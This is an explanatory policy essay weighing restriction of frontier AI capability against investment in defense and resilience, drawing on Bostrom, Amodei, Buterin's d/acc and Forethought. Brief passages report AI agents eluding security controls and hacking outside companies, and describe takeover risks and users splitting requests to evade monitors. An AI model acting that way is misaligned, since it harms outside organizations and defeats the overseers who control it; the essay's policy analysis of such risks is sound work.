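# Building defenses or concentrating AI capability: how to respond to AI-enabled threats

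## The threats, the possible responses and the terms of the debate

Some AI models can now do work that an attacker would otherwise need trained people to do, such as finding a way into a company's network. Governments and the companies that build these models can respond in two broad ways. They can limit who gets to use the capability, or they can spend on defenses so that attacks fail more often and do less damage when they succeed. People who accept the same evidence still disagree about whether, if AI makes serious attacks easier, that justifies restricting AI to a few hands, investing in defense, or both. Much of their disagreement is about the drawbacks of restriction, which may keep tools from the people who repair software as well as from the people who break into it, and which leaves somebody in control of the tools.

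Four threats drive the debate, and most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The first threat is cyberattack. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models from the American company OpenAI, with their safeguards disabled, had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The second is biological attack, where the concern is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what other tools allow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.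 The third is military advantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month in work to protect allied networks, which shows heavy use but not how much advantage it brings. The fourth is AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, acting outside their instructions. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic reported incidents over the summer of 2026 in which their models eluded security controls and attacked outside websites.

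These threats have different causes, which matters for the choice of response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by what is mainly responsible: a person who uses AI to do harm (misuse), a system that pursues goals other than the ones people intended (misalignment), or the way AI settles into society as a whole (systemic risk). Restriction addresses misuse most directly because it reduces the number of possible attackers. It does less about an AI agent that misbehaves at an approved company. The paper also counts the control of AI by fewer and fewer actors as a systemic risk, so under its scheme restriction can add to systemic risk.

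### Restriction, resilience and concentration

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, is a policy of limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability. One common method for AI is gated access, in which a company offers a capability only to approved users and monitors how they use it. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic offers its model Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for defensive security work. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, for what it calls trusted defenders.

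A company can gate a model, and later tighten or loosen the gate, only while it keeps the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behavior, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that users can get around such a model's built-in safeguards by training it a little further, at small cost, and that licence terms are a weak barrier. They cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

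The central term on the defensive side is resilience, which means a society's capacity to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from attacks, taking the attackers' capability as given. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) starts from the ability of communities to cope with outside stresses, then describes a tension between coping, which preserves existing arrangements, and adapting, which changes them. A hospital that restores its records from a backup after an attack has coped. If it also replaces the software the attackers exploited, it has adapted and will probably handle the next attack better.

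Much of this work does not involve AI models. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers with robust screening. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists this measure under societal resilience. The paper argues that capability also spreads through improvements outside the models. Controls on models may miss those improvements, so resilience has to address the threats that result.

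Unlike nonproliferation, concentration of capability is a state of affairs, in which only a few firms, officials or states can use the most powerful AI. It can result from policy or simply from the cost of building frontier models, and it can occur at three levels. Among firms, it means a handful of companies own the leading models. Within a government, it means a small group of officials directs the most powerful systems and other institutions have nothing comparable with which to check them. Among states, it means one or two countries have the capability and the rest depend on them. Concentration can be low at one level and high at another. If a country licensed ten competing developers and no other country had a frontier developer, there would be little concentration among that country's firms but complete concentration among states. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes concentration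 as high today among both firms and states, with a small number of firms in one or two jurisdictions controlling access to the technology. The states that host those firms can cut others off.

### The offense-defense balance

The safety gained from a given amount of defense spending depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. The idea comes from security studies, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave it an influential form in 1978. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar an opponent spends on offensive forces. He separately asked whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait and absorb the attack.

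Whether an arms race escalates depends on the relative cost of offense and defense. If fifty cents of defense cancels a dollar of offense, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race dies down. If canceling that dollar takes two dollars, states with equal budgets do better to build forces for attack. This sharpens the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make other states less safe. Crises depend instead on the advantage of striking first, because a side that expects to gain from it has a reason not to wait. Debates about AI mostly use the argument about cost.

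Many experts have failed to measure the balance between offense and defense. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, but they were wrong because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the first analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had given the advantage back to defense, but further study of the war left the question unsettled.

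In cyber conflict, whether AI appears to favor attack or defense can depend on how a successful defense is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in capture-the-flag contests, in which each side attacks the other's machines while keeping its own services running. When a defense counted as successful only if the service also stayed available, the success rate for defending no longer differed significantly from the rate for gaining a first foothold. This does not show that the two rates were equal. Both sides worked on the same targets under the same conditions, which isolates the difficulty of each role but leaves out a delay that hurts real defenders, such as hospitals that are slow to install software fixes.

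The balance also depends on who is spending, and how much. *Sovereign by necessity?* takes up Rebecca Slayton's argument that it depends on the cost of creating and managing capable organizations, which falls unevenly. A large bank and a small town may face the same attackers with very different staffs. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who applied the concept to cybersecurity in 2019, found that increased investment by both sides tends to favor the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high. For example, if a program contains a limited number of flaws, early searches turn up many that nobody has fixed, but few remain after enough searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that this result holds only if companies invest in defense, because a company that spends nothing loses to an attacker who spends anything at all.

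The balance between offense and defense also varies with the kind of attack. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, although somebody has to install it. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person, and few vaccines protect against a new pathogen. Almost nothing can stop a large nuclear missile attack, but the threat of retaliation discourages one much as a strong defense would. Retaliation requires the victim to identify the attacker, so the threat of it works poorly against anonymous criminals.

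### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula shows where restriction and defense each do their work. It is illustrative, and its figures estimate nothing real.

Expected harm per year = number of capable actors × chance that each attacks in a year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Suppose 1,000 actors have the capability, each has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 billion of damage. On average, that gives ten attacks a year, one of which succeeds, and an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Restriction lowers the number of actors, while defense lowers the success rate. Resilience in the wider sense can also lower the damage, since a society that recovers quickly loses less. The table varies the number of actors and the success rate, and holds the chance of attack and the damage fixed.

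| Case | Capable actors | Success rate | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1,000 | 10% | $1 billion |
| Restriction | 100 | 10% | $0.1 billion |
| Defense | 1,000 | 1% | $0.1 billion |
| Both | 100 | 1% | $0.01 billion |
| Restriction that also takes tools from defenders | 100 | 20% | $0.2 billion |
| The same, with restriction that leaks | 500 | 20% | $1 billion |

In this example, restriction and defense reduce harm equally only because restriction cuts the number of attackers tenfold and defense cuts their success rate tenfold. If restriction also deprives defenders of tools and doubles the attackers' success rate, it still removes four fifths of the harm. But if it also leaks, so that 500 attackers remain, the gain disappears. Restriction helps only if it divides the number of attackers by more than it multiplies their success rate.

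*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) in effect puts the real world near the bottom of the table. Saxe argues that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so attackers keep most of what they need, while defenders, who are far more numerous and control the software under attack, lose the best tools. Someone who thinks those few months matter a great deal, or that approved defenders can do most of the repair work, would choose a higher row.

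The formula treats all actors as alike, but the hundred who remain after a restriction may include intelligence services with a success rate far above 10%. It also gives only the average loss. One billion-dollar attack every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic both average $1 billion a year, but a government might reasonably pay more to avoid the pandemic.

The largest omission is the risk that whoever holds the restricted capability will abuse it. A fuller account adds a separate term for this risk, the chance of abuse multiplied by the damage it would do. In the example, restriction without side effects saves $0.9 billion a year. If an abusive holder could do $1 trillion of damage, an added 0.09% chance of abuse a year, about one in 1,100, would cancel that saving. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a company or a government, so people who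 agree on every number in the table can still disagree about restriction.

A demonstration of capability, such as AISI's test, settles little by itself. The test provides only partial evidence about one factor, the chance of success. The simulated network had no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. No such test could show how many people will have the capability a year later, or how many flaws defenders will fix with the same models in the meantime.

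Institutions have therefore reacted differently to advances in cyber capability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a step toward defense after the test by telling organizations to revisit their risk assessments. China's commerce ministry had already proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and the Chinese company Alibaba released the newest version of its Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson report. Evidence of a dangerous capability shows that some response is necessary, but choosing one also requires an assumption about how long a restriction will hold or how quickly defenders will act.

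Governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The main proposals differ in how much they would invest in defense and how widely they would spread capability. One, from Özcan and colleagues, combines investment in public preparedness with tiered release, in which developers open a model's weights only as far as they can demonstrate safety. Another, d/acc, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, would speed up defensive technology without giving central authorities more power. The placements are approximate.

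| Proposal | Investment in defense | Spread of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation alone | Low | A few firms or states |
| Controls on AI, with resilience as a complement (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*) | Medium to high | Limited, but wider than the controls intend |
| A head start for defenders through gated access | High, mostly on finding and fixing flaws | Approved users first, others later |
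| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Medium to high | Wider as developers demonstrate safety |
| Wide access to closed models under monitoring, and more open-weight releases (Saxe) | High, mostly by defenders themselves | Wide |
| d/acc (Buterin) | Very high | Wide for defensive tools, with no central holder |

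## The case for keeping dangerous capability in few hands

The broadest argument for restriction concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. He also notes that a technology cannot be uninvented.

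### Bostrom's argument

Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't keep this secret for long, because he has to explain the danger to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, and others will discover it anyway. If the US government bans nuclear physics, people guess at the reason, and scientists abroad continue their research. If governments seize glass and batteries, some people still hide enough to destroy cities.

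Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the deaths of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present order, in which police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something nearly everyone condemns, no institution reliably solves problems between states when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Most people pursue ordinary self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

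Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table applies his scheme to restriction and is not his own.

| Type | What goes wrong | Does keeping the technology in few hands help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out | Yes, while the restriction holds |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have a reason to, such as fear that a rival will strike first | No, because a few states are enough |
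| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | In principle, but it withholds something almost everyone wants |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | A hidden risk causes disaster by accident, as if a physics experiment destroyed the planet | Only if the few are more careful |

AI could contribute to the "easy nukes" type by supplying expertise that amateurs lack. The danger would depend on both how easy a weapon is to build and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb. But if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. AI could also produce a "safe first strike" problem. Bostrom's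 example is a race to build superhuman AI, in which the leader may launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead.

He considers four ways to stabilize such a world. A general halt to technology would require inventors everywhere to stop and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favors delaying especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little against the "easy nukes" type. The reason is mathematical, and it applies to restriction too. Suppose 1,000 people are able and willing to use a new weapon, and nobody knows how many attacks would devastate civilization. The number could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, with each power of ten equally likely. The share of the risk removed by a cut in the number of attackers is then

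share removed = log(factor of the cut) ÷ log(number of attackers before the cut)

Halving the number of attackers removes 10% of the risk, or 5% if the range runs to a million and a million attackers exist. These figures match Bostrom's rough estimate of 5% or 10%. By the same arithmetic, a restriction that cut the number of attackers tenfold would remove between a sixth and a third of the risk. It would remove nine tenths if harm were proportional to the number of attackers. Restriction therefore provides much less protection against weapons that might devastate civilization after a handful of attacks, unless it brings the number of attackers close to zero.

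That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behavior, and officers review the recordings and send police. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. But policing within states cannot stop the states themselves, and a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. A world facing the worst technologies would therefore also need an authority able to compel states. Bostrom adds that governments might have to build these powers in advance, because a discovery could leave only hours or days to act and a surveillance system takes years to build.

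He does not recommend them. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, in proportion to the chance that it is true, but that other considerations could outweigh this reason.

### How well the premises hold

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the urn contains no black ball. A weakness of the image is that it fixes each ball's color in advance, when whether a technology devastates civilization depends partly on the defenses that exist when it arrives. Bostrom accepts this, saying that the order of inventions matters and that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection. His argument therefore allows for investment in defense, since a vaccine technology invented early enough could turn a black ball gray. But he argues that defense fails wherever destruction keeps its advantage even after both sides have the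 best technology possible. Nobody has shown whether AI will lead to a weapon with that lasting advantage.

There is better evidence that some people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. That figure is a guess, and many people who want mass destruction could not organize a year-long project. AI may make such projects easier, because a capable model can help with planning as well as with science.

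The most serious objection is that the argument assumes the guardians are trustworthy, including whoever commands the officers who watch the recordings. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow experiments that would reveal a better way. He calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". His hypothesis does not require the guardians to be legitimate, since a superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would also satisfy it. As powerful actors with few constraints, the guardians might create a danger of the "safe first strike" type.

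Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. Another reply is that the guardians need only be less dangerous than the alternative. A government that releases a pathogen can expect retaliation and may infect its own people, while an anonymous attacker who wants to die fears neither. This argument works for weapons that endanger their user but works poorly for surveillance, which a ruler can turn on the population without much fear of retaliation.

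Bostrom would start with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers get the DNA they order without owning a synthesis machine.

### Amodei on open-weight models

AI companies that keep their models on their own computers already work in roughly this way. Open-weight models are the exception. On July 27, 2026, Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It followed reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

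Amodei argues that open-weight models can carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and developers cannot withdraw the weights after release. He also disputes the claim, made in an open letter signed by many technology companies, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and he worries most about biology.

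He nevertheless opposes a ban. Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, he points out, so forbidding those businesses to use the models would not stop them. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. What he wants is mandatory testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says that testing would have to be global to work, and that even China's government would need to take part. (He also supports chip controls and action against the copying of American models, mainly because of rivalry with China.)

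The claims about released weights are hard to dispute. The claim about attackers and defenders is more speculative, and Amodei proposes to settle it by testing. But like AISI's test, those tests would not measure how quickly defenders would put the same model to use.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so critics suspect that it benefits from restriction. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports a broader charge from Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a software company that works for defense and security agencies. Karp says Anthropic and OpenAI began talking about government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances, now that open-weight models are putting them under strain. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "dubious".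 Companies may need an exemption to agree to slow down together, but it could also protect a cartel.

Amodei replies that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, and that he opposes it. The tests he proposes would also bind his own company. A company's motive does not make its argument false, and released weights cannot be recalled whoever makes the argument. The motive matters more for the design of the rules. If models with dangerous capabilities could be released only with safeguards that their developers can enforce afterwards, every open-weight model with such capabilities would fail. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could then come close to the ban that Amodei rejects. He mentions research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, which could prevent this if it succeeds. The suspicion of self-interest is a good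 reason to let someone other than the companies set the thresholds.

Another criticism is that restriction does not address the open-weight models that people can already download. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the defenses Amodei had proposed in an earlier essay fail once attackers have the weights, and that the only general proposal left resembles Bostrom's panopticon, a system of worldwide surveillance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had expected that by the time open models became dangerous, much stronger closed models would be at work and would discover and shut down any terrorist group that was building a bioweapon. The essay calls this doubtful because open models trail by only six to twelve months and no country could impose worldwide surveillance alone.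 If the lead is that short, other measures will have to take over from restriction when it runs out.

### What restriction consists of

Pre-release testing comes first, and for an open-weight model it is the developer's last chance to act. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that most large developers commit in advance to certain measures if testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. They may limit the model to verified users or, as Anthropic did with Mythos, withhold it from the public. Testing can keep a developer from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model, but it cannot prove a model harmless. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 although it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

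Even an accurate test of a model may come too late to matter, because blocking its release achieves little when people can already download equally capable models. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang notes that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but that open-weight models from other companies did about as well.

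Weight security means protecting a model's trained parameters from theft. Every other restriction on a closed model depends on it, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But security cannot stop a rival from training an equally capable model. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, but according to Bostrom the Soviet program would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

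Identity checks strengthen gated access by making it harder for someone who has lost access to return under a new name. Together, the two measures deter casual misuse well, but they do less against a person with a clean record or an intruder who takes over an approved user's account. For example, the FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory who had authorized access to anthrax. The United States now requires laboratories to assess staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom points out that no worldwide system exists, so people can look for a country with laxer rules.

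Monitoring covers some of these gaps because it continues after release. A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious patterns, update its filters, cut off a user or shut the model down. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, because people find ways around a model's own training. But a monitor often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, because both can make the same request, such as finding the flaws in a program. An attacker can also split a suspicious task into harmless-looking requests from several accounts.

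Townhall recounts that in July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's own agents hacked outside companies. None of these controls on customers would have prevented that. To reduce that risk, a company has to test and monitor its internal systems as strictly as those it sells, and outsiders have to be able to check that it does.

### A single national or allied project

The strongest form of restriction would bring all frontier development in a country or alliance into one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for something close to this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years and thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese espionage. He predicted that the US government would take over AI development, much as it had with the atomic bomb, and he welcomed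 this because it would bring better security and an established chain of command. He also thought a secure lead would allow time to solve safety problems.

Later that year, a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who responded by calling an AGI race "a suicide race".

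In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought compare one project with several. They conclude, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

The clearest benefit of a single American project is that it would end the race between Western companies, which gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow the race and because rivals sometimes compete to be safer or expose each other's failures. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might centralize too, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had justified the project as a race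 against China might find it politically difficult to pause.

The arguments about security are more evenly balanced. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 23%, so a single project at 5% would be much safer. But a single project would be a more valuable target, and if the strongest intelligence services concentrated on it, its risk might approach or exceed 23%. Forethought suggests that a merger would therefore do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China. The US government could also get part of the benefit without a merger by providing or requiring strong protection for several companies.

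The main drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. With no rival projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect abuse, such as a model that somebody has secretly trained to be loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would be closely tied to the government that is supposed to check it. Davidson and Hadshar consider safeguards, including limiting the project to training and testing models, which it would share with private companies to adapt and sell. They doubt that such rules would hold, because nothing would force such a powerful project to keep obeying them. A company with competitors, by contrast, must offer its services or lose business.

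Their conclusion depends on how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they say someone more worried about AI takeover, or about the spread of world-ending weapons, could reasonably favor a single project. Their comparison also assumes that all the projects are closed. Several companies with good security can already keep a dangerous model from the public, so restricting access does not by itself require a merger. To be justified, a merger would have to reduce theft or racing enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

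Later proposals try to divide control among states. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), presented as unfinished work, explores a joint project run by several governments. One model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite communications network. Forethought's researchers say this model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Member governments could check one another, but their shared power might be enormous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

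The American political dispute in 2026 is largely over whether to distrust companies or the government with control of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a technology he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer rejects central control or ownership by the government in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a similar worry about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency sets rules. It objects that the agency would decide which advanced systems may proceed, and that politicians could bend those decisions to their own ends. Nationalization would remove the companies' profit motive, but it would also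 put the regulator and the developer under the same government.

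## The case for building defenses and spreading the means to use them

A society can respond to AI-enabled threats by making attacks fail rather than by limiting who can attack, on the assumption that attackers will get the capability anyway. Most supporters of this approach also argue that defenders need the same AI tools as attackers, so companies should make those tools widely available. The best-known version is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2023.

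### Buterin's d/acc

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued for advancing technology and markets as enthusiastically as possible. Buterin agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it does harm. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He wants people to deliberately speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, an approach he calls "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration.

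He sorts defensive technology into four classes.

| Class | What it guards against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Tools for living without long supply chains, satellite internet |
| Biological | Pandemics, natural or deliberate | Air filters, cheap rapid tests, locally made vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where people readily agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
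| Information | Deception, where people often disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes how the biological defenses might work together in a 2042 pandemic. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out because filtered indoor air had already slowed it. A hypothetical example shows why he wants several defenses at once. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters reduce this to two. If 60% of infected people then stay home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 1.2 and the outbreak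 would grow.

Buterin ties defense to decentralization because he thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest side wins, or they accept a protector who then stays in power. He thinks Switzerland could give its cantons so much power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He sees the opposite on the open steppes of Eurasia, where invasion was easy. The best conditions, in his view, combine easy voluntary trade with difficult invasion, as in Switzerland and island states. Technology can create similar conditions. Faster vaccines reduce the need to police people who spread a disease, and secure computers reduce the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

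The historical examples are only suggestive. Afghanistan's mountains have made it hard to conquer but haven't made it liberal, and Buterin himself notes that local strongmen can rob and oppress people where a central power doesn't reach. Some defenses also concentrate power. A castle protected the lord who owned it, and the fight against spam has made it so hard to run an independent mail server that a few large providers now dominate email. Buterin therefore wants technology that favors defenders and also works without a central authority. Air testers and open-source vaccines do both. A national surveillance network might protect people well, but it would depend on a central authority.

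He distrusts central authorities even as protectors. He argues that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Respondents to nine small online polls he ran seem to share some of this distrust. He asked whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start. Depending on the poll, the group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Many respondents were probably his followers, so the general public might answer differently.

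The defensive half of d/acc predates the name. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the principle of differential technology development, which is to delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it. Bostrom's wish to speed up protective technologies follows the same principle. A powerful central authority could put this principle into practice, but Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

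### If defense comes too slowly

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) another three, nobody has time to build all these defenses. Governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

Buterin prefers to make people who use AI to do harm legally liable, and to place some liability on the companies that develop and deploy it. He also suggests that the owners of equipment should be liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a data center or a biology laboratory a financial reason to secure its equipment. But liability does little to restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

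If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts it down unless three major international bodies sign an authorization every week. Each authorization would cover all the hardware at once, so nobody could exempt a favored army or company. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

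This proposal fits poorly with the rest of d/acc. The hardware would need signatures from all three bodies, so any one of them could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. The all-or-nothing design limits abuse of this power, since a body could not keep its friends' machines running while stopping everyone else's. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

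He also doubts that distributing AI among many companies would keep any one system from dominating. Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to keep any single program from running most of their network, cutting the leading program's share from above 70% to under 45%. He fears that among AI systems that improve themselves, a small lead could grow too quickly for anyone to correct. In 2023 he asked whether banning research into extremely advanced AI, while requiring permitted models to be open source, might be more popular than licensing a few developers. His program is therefore much more selective than releasing everything.

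### The open letter of July 2026

Many technology companies support a simpler case for wide access. On July 24, 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter in favor of open-weight models. Amodei's statement was partly a reply to it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies and other organizations had signed the letter by August 2. The signatories include Meta, Amazon, Google and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI signed later than the first group, and Anthropic is not on the list.

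The signatories admit that open weights carry risks, including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can steal them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If society relies on only a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards.

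The argument about comparable capability supports access for defenders, but it does not by itself require open weights, since a company can give defenders a capable closed model. Open weights add independence, because a defender can run the model on its own computers, adapt it and keep using it if a supplier withdraws service. The signatories also rely heavily on an imperfect comparison with open-source software. When volunteers fix a flaw in a program, users are protected once they install the new version, but if a released model helps attackers, they can keep using it after researchers publish a safer one. The letter discusses only cyberattacks and does not mention biology, which worries Amodei most.

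The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want the law to protect distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, except where it involves unlawful extraction from closed models. None of these measures would pay for a hospital to replace old software or for volunteers to repair widely used programs.

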